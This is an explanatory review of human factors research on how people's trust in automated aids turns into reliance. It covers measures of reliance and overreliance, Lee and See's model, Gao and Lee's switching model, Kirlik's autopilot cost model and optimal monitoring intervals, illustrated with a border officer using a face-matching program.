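# From trust to reliance on automation, and how workload changes the step between them

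## What trust, reliance and workload mean, and how they are measured

Trust in automation is a subject of human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Automation means any machine that does something a person used to do, from an autopilot to a program that reads X-rays. Often the machine only recommends and a person decides. Researchers have studied for decades when people accept the recommendation, when they check it first, and how time pressure and other tasks affect that choice. People often use the machines they trust, but the correlation is weak enough that the attitude and the behavior need separate names and measures.

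Suppose an officer at a border desk compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. A program also compares the two faces and displays "same" or "different", but the officer makes the final decision. Matching unfamiliar faces is hard. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) put the usual error rate at 10 to 20 per cent in ideal conditions, even for people who do it professionally, in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. The officer therefore has reason to want the program's help, but also to be careful with it, because it makes mistakes too.

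Her trust is what she thinks and feels about the program. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning she could lose something if the agent fails. Her intention to rely is her decision, before acting, to use the program. She bases it on her trust and on other attitudes, such as her opinion of her own skill at comparing faces. Reliance is the act of entering the program's answer as her own. Before she does so, she may check the answer by going back to the two faces and comparing the ears or the jaw.

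Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but do not have time to switch it on. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a judge distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases a sentence on its score, either because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

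Deliberate checking means testing the advice against the raw evidence or one's own judgement before accepting it. Convenience reliance means accepting the advice without such a test because that saves time or effort. Neither term implies that the behaviour is sensible or unwise. An officer who rechecks every pair may delay the queue and overturn correct answers, while one who never rechecks may be right to rely on a program that makes fewer errors than she does. Convenience reliance is harder to observe because its definition includes a reason. A camera can show that the officer did not look at the photo again, but not whether she was saving effort or was already sure.

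### Wrong advice, alarms and silence

Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Older papers call these "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

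The case-by-case definition can count a person as overrelying even when she follows the best policy available to her. Suppose a program is right on 92 pairs in 100, an officer is right on 70, and she can't tell which of the program's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to follow the program every time, but under this definition she overrelies on the 8 pairs it gets wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by comparing how often a person follows the advice with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would follow it given the same information. They count only a higher rate than that as overreliance. They also distinguish the accuracy lost by following the advice at the wrong overall rate from the accuracy lost by following it at the right rate but on the wrong cases. Most experiments use the case-by-case definition,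 which requires only the answers given and the correct answers.

Alarms need a further distinction, between acting on an alert and acting on its absence. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) set out this distinction, which *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested. Suppose the program stays silent unless it detects a mismatch. An officer who stops a traveller because of an alert shows compliance, while one who waves a traveller through because there was no alert shows reliance in a narrow sense. Human-factors papers often call both "dependence". Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, does this too, and also applies the word to aids without alarms, such as self-driving systems.

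In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and narrow reliance only on how often silence is correct. In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether people keep the two separate, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. In some blocks they saw a red ("threat") or green ("no threat") cue beforehand, and in others they saw no cue. The measure was the threshold *c* from signal detection theory, which is lower when a person is readier to report a target.

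*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after an alarm

Reliance = *c* after an all-clear − *c* without cues

Here z converts a rate into units of the standard normal distribution. Both measures are zero if the cue changes nothing. Green cues that were right 95 per cent of the time, instead of 75, made no detectable difference to compliance with the red ones. With green cues right 90 per cent of the time throughout, students relied on them when the red cues were 95 per cent right, but showed no reliance on them when the red cues were 75 per cent right. False alarms therefore reduced reliance on the aid's all-clear as well. Each comparison included only 30 people, so the failure to detect an effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the effect found on reliance.

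### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology. They argue that only questionnaires and physiological signals address trust as an attitude, because behaviour is something trust may lead to. Patton objects for the same reason to studies that treat use of an aid as a measure of trust in it, since those studies cannot then test whether trust leads to use.

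A related weakness of questionnaires is that many mix questions about the attitude with questions about intentions, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out. A person who ticks "I would follow this system's advice" is reporting an intention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) interprets its scale of trusting beliefs and intentions as a measure of "subjective reliance". A correlation between such a scale and later behaviour partly reflects the link between intending to do something and doing it, so it may overstate how well trust itself predicts behaviour. Trust also changes as people gain experience with an aid, and a single rating at the end of a session misses that. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* recommends pairing questionnaires with observed behaviour.

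### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate. The switch rate, which needs a first answer from before the person saw the advice, is more demanding. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give the formulas:

Agreement rate = final answers that match the aid's ÷ all answers

Switch rate = answers changed to match the aid's ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the aid's

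Suppose the officer judges 100 pairs, first alone and then with the program's answer shown. Her first answers match the program's on 70 pairs. She switches to the program's answer on 12 of the other 30 and changes nothing else, so her agreement rate is 82 per cent and her switch rate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. A colleague's first answers match the program's on only 55 pairs, and he switches on 27 of the other 45. His agreement rate is also 82 per cent, but his switch rate is 60 per cent.

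Agreement alone therefore cannot prove reliance. The officer would have given the same answers on 70 pairs even if the program had been out of order that day. Guo and colleagues account for this by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. They hold that the level of reliance is undefined when the two coincide.

The same problem affects counts of overreliance. Suppose the program is right on 24 of the officer's 30 disagreements with it and wrong on 6, and she switches to its answer on 10 of the 24 and 2 of the 6. She has followed a third of the wrong advice that contradicted her, which is overreliance of 33 per cent. Suppose there are also 4 pairs on which she and the program made the same mistake independently. A researcher who counts every wrong program answer that matches her final answer gets 6 out of 10,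 and reports overreliance of 60 per cent. Both ways of counting are common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted final answers only and ten counted changes from the first answer.

A reliance rate also depends on which trials it is calculated over. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), an experiment close to the passport case, 129 people each judged 78 pairs of faces, saw "same" or "different" from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. The published counts add up to 1,651 changed decisions in 10,062 trials, or 16 per cent. But first answers were right only 65.3 per cent of the time, so person and system disagreed on between 2,718 and 4,266 trials, and the changes amount to between 39 and 61 per cent of those disagreements. A rate over all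 trials can also rise just because first answers get worse and leave more to change, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge.

For numerical answers there is the weight of advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to research on how people take advice from one another:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first estimates a traveller's age at 30, the program estimates 40, and she settles on 34, the weight is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. When her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so here too agreement gives no information about reliance.

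These measures require people to give a first answer, and asking for one can change how they respond to advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis used a design with two or more steps. Participants in such studies have already done the work that convenience reliance would have saved them, so the switch rate may well understate how readily people accept advice when they don't have to think first. In ordinary use there may be no first answer to record. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) makes this point about students, who often turn to a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

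Researchers can measure reliance without asking anyone to commit to an answer beforehand by comparing people who see the advice with a separate group who never do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this case by case. If 40 per cent of the unaided group disagree with the program about a pair, and only 25 per cent of the advised group do, the acceptance rate for that pair is (40 − 25) ÷ 40, or 37.5 per cent. The result describes groups and cannot identify which individuals relied on the advice. The method also records a zero for every case on which the whole unaided group agreed with the program, which lowers the average even though such cases provide no evidence either way.

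### Signs of checking

These rates don't show whether a person checked the advice before accepting it, so researchers also track eye movements or log how often people open the raw data behind a recommendation. Patton cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which an aid missed many targets, so when it was silent, operators looked more often at the task it was supposed to be monitoring.

Looking at the evidence suggests that someone is checking the program's answer but doesn't prove it. People can look at a photo without comparing it to anything, and an officer who has two screens to watch will look less at each, whatever she thinks of the program. Patton also notes that some researchers treat frequent looks at the raw data as evidence of low trust, while others treat glances as evidence of low dependence, which again confuses an attitude with an action. In some experiments, participants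 can't check the answer against the evidence at all. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could check it only against their memory and their first judgement.

### Workload and time pressure

Task load is what the situation demands, such as the number of items to track. Workload is the share of a person's mental resources that those demands take up, so the same queue can be a light workload for a veteran and a heavy one for a trainee. Concurrent task load comes from outside the task that the aid assists. In Patton's example, the task of driving stays the same, but a foggy evening in heavy traffic demands more of the driver than a clear day on an empty road. At the border desk, blurred photos raise the load of the matching task itself, while a radio that the officer must monitor raises the concurrent load. Blurred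 photos also make her own judgement worse, which gives her a reason to follow the program apart from any strain, whereas the radio doesn't affect how clear the photos are.

Researchers can estimate workload from performance on the main task, but while a person has resources to spare, performance stays near its ceiling and does not reflect extra demands. Performance falls once demands pass what Patton and others call the "red line", where resources run out. Below that line, people's own ratings are more informative. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, asks people how demanding a task was, how much effort it took and how well they think they did. It measures subjective workload, which may not rise and fall with task load.

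Experimenters can impose time pressure in three ways, by limiting how long people see the evidence, how long they have to respond, or how long they have to finish a whole set of cases. Hua and colleagues limited viewing to 2, 5 or 10 seconds but let people take as long as they wanted to answer. The limit worked by making people's own first answers less reliable; accepting the system's answer saved them no viewing time. When response time is limited instead, the evidence stays available, but people must choose between checking it and answering in time.

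A time limit on a whole set of decisions is closer to most workplaces than a limit on each decision. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) used on-screen displays to keep people to a time target. In the later study, people had to finish a block of face pairs within a set period but could divide the time among the pairs as they liked. An officer working under such a limit can look longer at one doubtful passport, but she then has less time for the other travellers in the queue.

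## The view that trust guides reliance through an intention

For each passport in her queue, the officer can accept the program's answer or compare the two faces herself. On one influential view, whose best-known form comes from Lee and See, she chooses largely by how far she trusts the program. They start from the fact that people rarely fully understand the complex machines they work with, and that no set of procedures covers every situation. The officer doesn't know how the program weighs a beard against a jawline, but she has an attitude towards the program and can act on that attitude in a second. Lee and See expect trust to matter less where work is stable and procedures cover nearly everything.

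### From belief to act

Lee and See adapted their account from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See treated trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour, and added that the result in turn affects the beliefs.

The officer first takes in information about the program and forms beliefs about it. The information concerns the program's performance (for example, how often it has been right), its process (how it compares two faces) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). It may come from the screen, training or colleagues' gossip. Performance seems to weigh heavily. Muir and Moray (1996) found in two experiments with a simulated process plant that operators' trust ratings rested mainly on how competent they thought the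 automation was (*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*). A newcomer has no track record to go on, but Lee and See note that a written description of what the automation was for was enough to give operators high initial trust in its purpose.

Her beliefs then turn into trust. She may reason from the evidence. She may judge the program by its category, trusting it because a government laboratory certified it, much as people trust an engineer because of the education and regulation behind the title. Or she may feel uneasy after seeing it make a bad mistake. Lee and See give feeling the largest role. They cite gambling experiments in which healthy people began to avoid risky choices before they could say which choices were risky, while patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could reason normally but kept choosing badly. These experiments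 make it plausible that feeling affects choices under uncertainty, but no machine gave advice in them, so they don't measure how much feeling affects the use of an aid.

Next the officer forms an intention, and Lee and See add workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk, self-confidence and exploratory behaviour as influences at this step. When the queue is long, she may want help from a program she only half trusts. If using it means scanning the passport again, she may not bother. She may hesitate to accept the program's answer of "same" when a mistake would let a wanted person through, and she may ignore the program because she thinks she is better at the job. She may also give it a batch of easy pairs to see how it behaves, even though she knows she could do them faster herself.

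An operator who firmly intends to rely on a system may still not do so. Lee and See list a lack of time to switch the system on and configuration errors among the obstacles. In a configuration error, the officer may have left the program in a mode that reads only the passport's chip. Lee and See also cite Kirlik's work on capable aids that people leave unused because engaging them takes more effort than it is worth.

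Whatever she does, she then sees some result, which changes her beliefs before the next case. At a border desk this feedback is poor because she seldom learns whether a traveller she waved through was an impostor. She mostly sees whether the program's answer matches her own.

The added influences make the account more realistic but also harder to test. If an operator uses an aid she distrusts, a defender of the account can attribute this to her workload. If she doesn't use an aid she trusts, the defender can cite self-confidence or lack of time. An experiment can count against the account only if it measures these influences as well as trust.

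### Why use can drift towards all or nothing

Suppose two officers, Anna and Ben, start with nearly the same opinion of the program, but only Anna trusts it enough to use it. She sees it get most pairs right and trusts it more. Ben works by hand, so he learns nothing new about the program and has no reason to change his mind. After a month, Anna uses it for everything and Ben still does all his work by hand. Lee and See argue that the loop can push people to fully automatic or fully manual control even when their initial trust differs only slightly.

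Monitoring adds to the effect, because people may watch automation less once they trust it, miss its occasional faults, and so trust it even more. In one of four experiments in Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), people running a simulated pasteurisation plant looked more often at the automatic controllers they distrusted, which fits this explanation.

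The divergence should be weaker where people can observe an aid without using it. If the passport program displays its answer on every pair, Ben will notice over time that it is usually right. He can't observe a pump controller this way, because it does nothing while he runs the pump by hand. Lee and See offer this as one reason trust in a pump controller did not fully recover after its reliability improved.

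Trust also lags behind events. In an experiment that Lee and his supervisor Neville Moray published in 1992, people rated their trust in the simulated plant at the end of every trial over three days. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With its products multiplied out, it reads:

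Trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t − 1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t − 1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t − 1)

Here t is the current trial and t − 1 the one before. Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault codes range from 1 to 4, for deviations of 15 to 35 per cent between what the operator set and what the machine delivered. If the largest fault lasts for one trial and performance holds steady, trust falls by 3.0 points at once. It is still 0.5 points below its starting level one trial later and 0.3 points below it after two. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling towards a level about 4.1 points below where it began. An operator whose trust changes this way may keep using a faulty pump for a while and then avoid it after it has been repaired.

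### Trust minus self-confidence

The officer can use her own judgement instead of the program, so her trust in the program doesn't by itself determine whether she uses it. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that people's use of automation depends on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in doing the job by hand. An officer who rates her trust in the program at 7 out of 10 would tend to use it if she rates her own skill at 5 and ignore it if she rates her skill at 9.

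Lee and See cite several studies that fit this rule. Errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, the automation copied each person's behaviour and performed exactly as well, yet people still had more confidence in themselves. The rule therefore predicts underreliance whenever people overrate their own skill, even if they judge the machine correctly. Patton later found that automation use followed changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence, and that perceived workload affected it too.

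Lee and Moray turned the rule into a time-series model, an equation that predicts each trial partly from the one before. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, it reads:

Use(t) = φ × use(t − 1) + A₁ × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × individual bias + random variation

Use is the percentage of the work that the operator leaves to the automation, and φ, A₁ and A₂ are weights. Individual bias is a person's general readiness to accept automation. In the second experiment of Lee's dissertation, the model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

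This large share is weaker evidence for trust than reviews often suggest, because the equation also includes self-confidence, previous use and individual bias. Suppose one operator runs the heater automatically on every trial and a colleague never does. Previous use and individual bias would reproduce both records perfectly without any trust ratings. The percentages show that the whole equation describes operators well, but not how much worse it would do without trust. The equation also pairs use with trust from the same trial, so a good fit cannot establish whether trust changed use or use changed trust, both of which Lee and See's loop predicts.

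Lee's third experiment gives the model some support. It repeated the result under different faults, and the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. The bias term may therefore include a broad kind of trust, a readiness to rely on machines in general, but this is not trust in the particular pump controller that the operator is deciding whether to use.

Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to predict how much work a fighter pilot would hand over during a ground attack. They had to assume the weights, and gave trust minus self-confidence a weight of 0.80 for an experienced pilot and 0.33 for an inexperienced one. They also set self-confidence at 100 minus the current percentage of danger. Their curves show how the equation behaves under those assumptions, but they did not test it with pilots.

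### A model of when people switch

Lee and Moray's equation describes how much automatic control operators use, but doesn't explain why they tend to stay with one kind of control and then switch completely. Gao and Lee (2006) built a model that explains this pattern in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. In decision field theory, a person's preference builds up as they consider the possible outcomes, and they act when it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of choices, in which each choice affects what the person sees before making the next. Their equations follow the same order as Lee and See's loop.

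Belief, if the person can observe the capability: B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

Belief, if the person cannot: B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [initial B − B(n − 1)]

Trust: T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × belief about the automation + noise

Self-confidence: SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n − 1) + s × belief about manual control + noise

Preference for automation: P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

C is the true capability of the automation or of the person working by hand, and n counts the steps. The parameter b₁ is 1 for a clear display, which makes belief equal to the last observed capability, and higher for an unclear one. When the person cannot observe the capability, belief gradually returns to its starting point at a rate set by b₀. The parameter s is the weight of new information, so a low s means strong inertia. An operator on automatic control switches to manual when P falls below −θ, and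 one on manual control switches to automatic when P rises above θ.

A short simulation shows the inertia. It uses three of Gao and Lee's settings (s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and a starting preference of 0.30), with no noise and a perfectly clear display. The automation's capability starts at 1.0 and the operator's is 0.7. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.3 for three steps.

| Step | Automation | Preference | Control in use |
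|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | working | 0.30 | automatic |
| 1 | faulty | −0.05 | automatic |
| 2 | faulty | −0.23 | automatic |
| 3 | faulty | −0.31 | manual |
| 4 | repaired | −0.01 | manual |
| 5 | repaired | 0.15 | manual |
| 6 | repaired | 0.22 | manual |
| 7 | repaired | 0.26 | manual |
| 8 | repaired | 0.28 | automatic |

The operator keeps using the faulty automation for two steps after she could have known it was faulty, and avoids the repaired automation for four. She takes longer to return because the working automation is only 0.3 better than she is, barely more than the threshold, while the faulty one was 0.4 worse.

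This run assumes that she can see how well the automation is working while she works by hand. If she can't, her belief is still near 0.3 after the repair and rises slowly towards 1.0. With b₀ at 50, one of the values Gao and Lee tried, she closes 2 per cent of the gap at each step and needs more than 150 steps to return to automatic control. Noise would bring many operators back sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that whether a given kind of automation lets operators see its performance during manual control may explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly after faults in some studies and not in others.

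They compared the model with data from 24 people who each ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant for 38 trials of four minutes. Within a trial, people usually used automatic control either the whole time or not at all. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance across four conditions. In its simulations, an operator whose trust equals her self-confidence uses the automation about 61 per cent of the time. This rises to 95 per cent if her trust is half a unit higher than her self-confidence, and falls to 11 per cent if it is half a unit lower.

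The model's fit depends heavily on the threshold. In the condition with the best fit, 79 per cent, setting the threshold to zero cut the fit to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators then switched back and forth within a trial. Removing the inertia of trust and self-confidence, by setting s to 1, cut it only to 77 per cent, although beliefs still carried over from step to step. The data therefore give clearer support to the idea that people tend to keep their current mode of control than to the idea that they do so because trust changes slowly. Gao and Lee also chose some settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, and they call for tests on other tasks.

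A deeper difficulty with using the model as evidence about trust is that Gao and Lee show the preference can be written without trust or self-confidence, as a running average of the difference between two beliefs: how good the automation is and how good the operator is. A person who felt nothing about the machine but slowly updated an estimate of which option worked better would make the same choices. Trust ratings supply some separate evidence, since simulated trust correlated with rated trust at 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlations were 0.47 to 0.86.

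### When trust should predict use

People who hold this view expect trust to matter more in some situations than in others. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's paper, argued in 2015 that trust should guide reliance most when the automation is complex, the situation is new, people can compare the machine's results with manual ones, and they are free to choose whether to rely on it. An officer in her first week with an opaque program has little to go on besides trust. After two years, she may have learned which photos it gets wrong and can use that knowledge instead. If her employer requires her to enter the program's answer, her trust doesn't affect what she enters.

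Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, support the points about complexity and novelty with research on autonomous combat systems, where trust and reliance were more strongly linked as complexity and novelty increased. The review also describes how Hoff and Bashir divide trust by its source. Dispositional trust comes from a person's character and background, learned trust from experience with the particular system, and situational trust from present conditions, including the person's mental load and mood. Situational trust can change within minutes, so a questionnaire at the start of a shift may miss how much an officer trusts the program once the queue is long.

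The link between trust and reliance may also depend on whether people think they are dealing with a machine. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, whose experiment Lee and See describe, let people hand over control of a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some knew that an automatic controller would run the pump, while others thought that another operator would, although it was the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over when people knew they were handing over to a machine. When they believed it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others. One explanation is that people feel solely responsible for what a machine does under their supervision, but share the responsibility with a colleague.

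### Attitude or intention

The discussion so far treats trust as an attitude. Another definition, at least as influential, comes from a 1995 paper on trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a "willingness" to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. By this definition, the officer who thinks well of the program but would never act on its answer does not trust it, whereas by Lee and See's definition she trusts it but has other reasons for not acting on its answer.

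Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two sides agree about the process and differ only over which part of it should be called trust. In both accounts, a person's opinion of the aid combines with other considerations to produce a decision to use it. Wisniewski and colleagues call the opinion "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the decision, which a person reaches by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. Their example is a driver who has allowed plenty of time for the usual route to work when an outdated navigation system suggests side roads. She judges the system accurately, but because she has little confidence in her own ability to navigate, she overestimates the danger of staying on the usual route and follows the bad advice.

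This reconciliation loses some distinctions, because Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived risk" for every attitude that does not concern the aid itself, including workload, effort and self-confidence. The model is simple, but it groups an officer who rejects the program's answer because she fears a disaster with one who rejects it because she is sure of what she saw. Lee and See's longer list keeps these attitudes apart, and a study of workload needs that list to separate workload from everything else. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) also keeps the stages separate in its model of how people use AI. In that model, perceptions of the system lead to attitudes and attitudes lead to behaviour, and trust is only one of the attitudes that can lead to use.

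How trust is defined also affects results, because a trust scale that includes intentions can make trust look like a better predictor of behaviour than it is. This matters for *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (Rehman, 2026), a survey that tests whether trust mediates the effect of people's beliefs about a system on their intention to rely on it.

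Rehman questioned 345 university-educated adults who had experience with automated systems that give recommendations. They rated a system's reliability, responsiveness and ease of use, and how much it would improve their work. They also rated their "affective trust" (emotional confidence in the system) and their intention to depend on it in future. Trust strongly predicted intention, with a standardised coefficient of 0.71. Rehman then split each belief's effect on intention into a part that ran through trust and a direct part. For perceived reliability, the total effect was 0.40, of which 0.18 ran through trust and 0.22 was direct. Trust accounted for between 42 and 46 per cent of the effect of each of the four beliefs about the system.

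This roughly fits Lee and See's account, since trust carries much of the influence of beliefs but not all of it. But Rehman collected all the ratings in a single survey, so the order from belief to trust to intention comes from the theory. People who already intend to keep using a system may rate it as more reliable and trustworthy for that reason. The measures of trust and intention also overlap. They scored 0.84 on a standard index of whether two scales measure different things, just under Rehman's limit of 0.85. Some of the trust items came from Mayer and colleagues, who define trust itself as a willingness.

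The survey also measured intention but not behaviour. Its "reliability" measure was how reliable people thought a system was, and nobody recorded the system's errors or whether people followed its advice. A full test would vary an aid's error rate, measure trust, and then record whether people used the aid. Lee's plant experiments come closer, because faults actually occurred in the simulation and the operators' use of the controllers could be observed. Rehman's respondents only said what they intended to do, without a queue behind them or a time limit that could have stopped them from doing it.

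## The view that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit

On this view, people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing the effort of checking it, or of using it at all, with what they expect to gain. Trust matters because it affects how many errors they expect, but someone whose trust hasn't changed may check the aid at one time and rely on it at another. For example, an officer with forty people waiting may accept an answer from the program that she would have checked on a quiet morning. Her trust in the program need not have changed, but comparing two faces takes time and attention, and she now has less of both to spare.

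### Why a good autopilot can go unused

The effort of using an aid can also be a reason not to use it. A computer multiplies far faster than a person, but writing a program to multiply 28 by 34 takes longer than doing it by hand. Kirlik (1991) gives this example in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* and uses the same reasoning to explain a puzzling result with a simulated helicopter.

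In that experiment, one person flew a scout helicopter for 30 minutes at a time and also typed commands to four other helicopters. The scout had an autopilot, which reached only 75 per cent of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The experimenters expected people to fly by hand, switch on the autopilot before typing, and switch it off afterwards. None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one almost never used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

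Switching on the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds because the pilot had to mark a destination on a map. Most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was urgent, and the crew could lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission if it was delayed. If the pilot let go of the stick without switching on the autopilot, the scout coasted to a stop without crashing.

Kirlik built a model from three properties of the task and three of the aid. The task properties are how often the second task comes up, how long it lasts, and what it costs to delay it. The aid properties are the time to engage it, the time to disengage it, and how well it performs compared with the person. In the model, the autopilot earns 1 point per second and manual flying earns M points. A scout left unattended while the pilot types earns nothing. Each second that urgent typing has to wait for the autopilot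 costs P points. Kirlik set typing sessions at 10 seconds, the gaps between them at 40 seconds and disengagement at 1 second. If engagement takes E seconds, the long-run averages in points per second are:

Always autopilot = 1

Always manual = 40M ÷ 50

Autopilot only while typing = (40M + 10 − P × E) ÷ (51 + E)

For a pilot who flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot, they come to:

| Time to engage | Cost of delay (P) | Always autopilot | Always manual | Autopilot only while typing |
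|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

The actual engagement time was about 8 seconds. With that delay, the experimenters' intended strategy gains nothing even when the typing can wait, and it does badly when the typing is urgent. That leaves the two pure strategies, and manual flying is better only if M is above 1.25. The better strategy could therefore be different for a skilled pilot and a clumsy one.

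This shows that the pilots' behaviour could have been sensible, but not that effort caused it. Kirlik built the model after seeing the surprising result and could not measure P. A stronger test would be to cut the engagement time to one second and see whether pilots started switching. The journal version, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (Kirlik, 1993), draws the general lesson that an aid removes some work but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it.

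The passport program displays its answer whether or not the officer asks for it, so using the answer takes her almost no effort, but checking it takes work. Wanting to save effort therefore makes her more likely to rely on the program, whereas it made some of the helicopter pilots less likely to rely on their automation.

### When effort seems worth making

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a psychological account of how much effort people will make. The framework has cognitive, social and motivational parts. The motivational part treats a person and an automated aid as a team of two and draws on research into why people slack off in groups.

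How hard someone works depends first on whether the effort seems necessary. An officer who thinks the program is better than she is may feel dispensable, like a student in a group with a star pupil. Effort also depends on whether the team's success will affect the final result, and on whether that result is worth the trouble. Dzindolet and colleagues call the last of these "outcome value" and define it as the importance of the outcome minus the cost of working hard. Rewards and penalties raise the importance, while other tasks, fatigue, boredom and the bother of switching between modes of control raise the cost. When the cost exceeds the importance, Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to make little effort and leave the work to the aid.

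Much of the support for this view comes from studies of people working in groups without machines. In a 1982 study by Harkins and Petty, people listed uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. Group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for. A difficult task may make people feel that their own contribution is needed. The study did not test whether they feel the same when working with a computer.

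The framework also treats effort as the opposite of using the aid, which leads to an odd prediction for when the stakes are high. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that soldiers in combat may care so much about the outcome that they never overrely and instead reject good aids, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who switched off their automated systems. But someone who cares about the outcome can also put effort into checking the aid and then follow it, like an officer who studies both faces for a minute before agreeing with the program.

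### How often a reliable aid needs watching

In a 2000 paper, Neville Moray, who had modelled trust with Lee, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the common practice of calling people complacent when they watch a reliable aid too little. To call behaviour complacent, they wrote, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy). An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so checking a machine that hardly ever fails takes attention away from something else. Someone who looks rarely and misses a fault may still have divided their attention as well as possible. On this argument, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look before they call anyone complacent.

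A simple calculation shows how rare those looks can be. Suppose each look costs k, faults occur λ times per hour, and each fault costs h per hour until the next look reveals it. If looks are T hours apart, a fault goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours on average.

Cost per hour = k ÷ T + λ × h × T ÷ 2

Best interval: T = √(2k ÷ (λ × h))

Suppose each check costs 1 unit and an unnoticed fault costs 200 units per hour. To minimize the average cost, the operator should check every hour if the machine fails once in 100 hours, but only every 10 hours if it fails once in 10,000 hours. In the second case, she will take 5 hours on average to notice a failure. She would sound negligent in an accident report, even though no other interval would have cost less on average.

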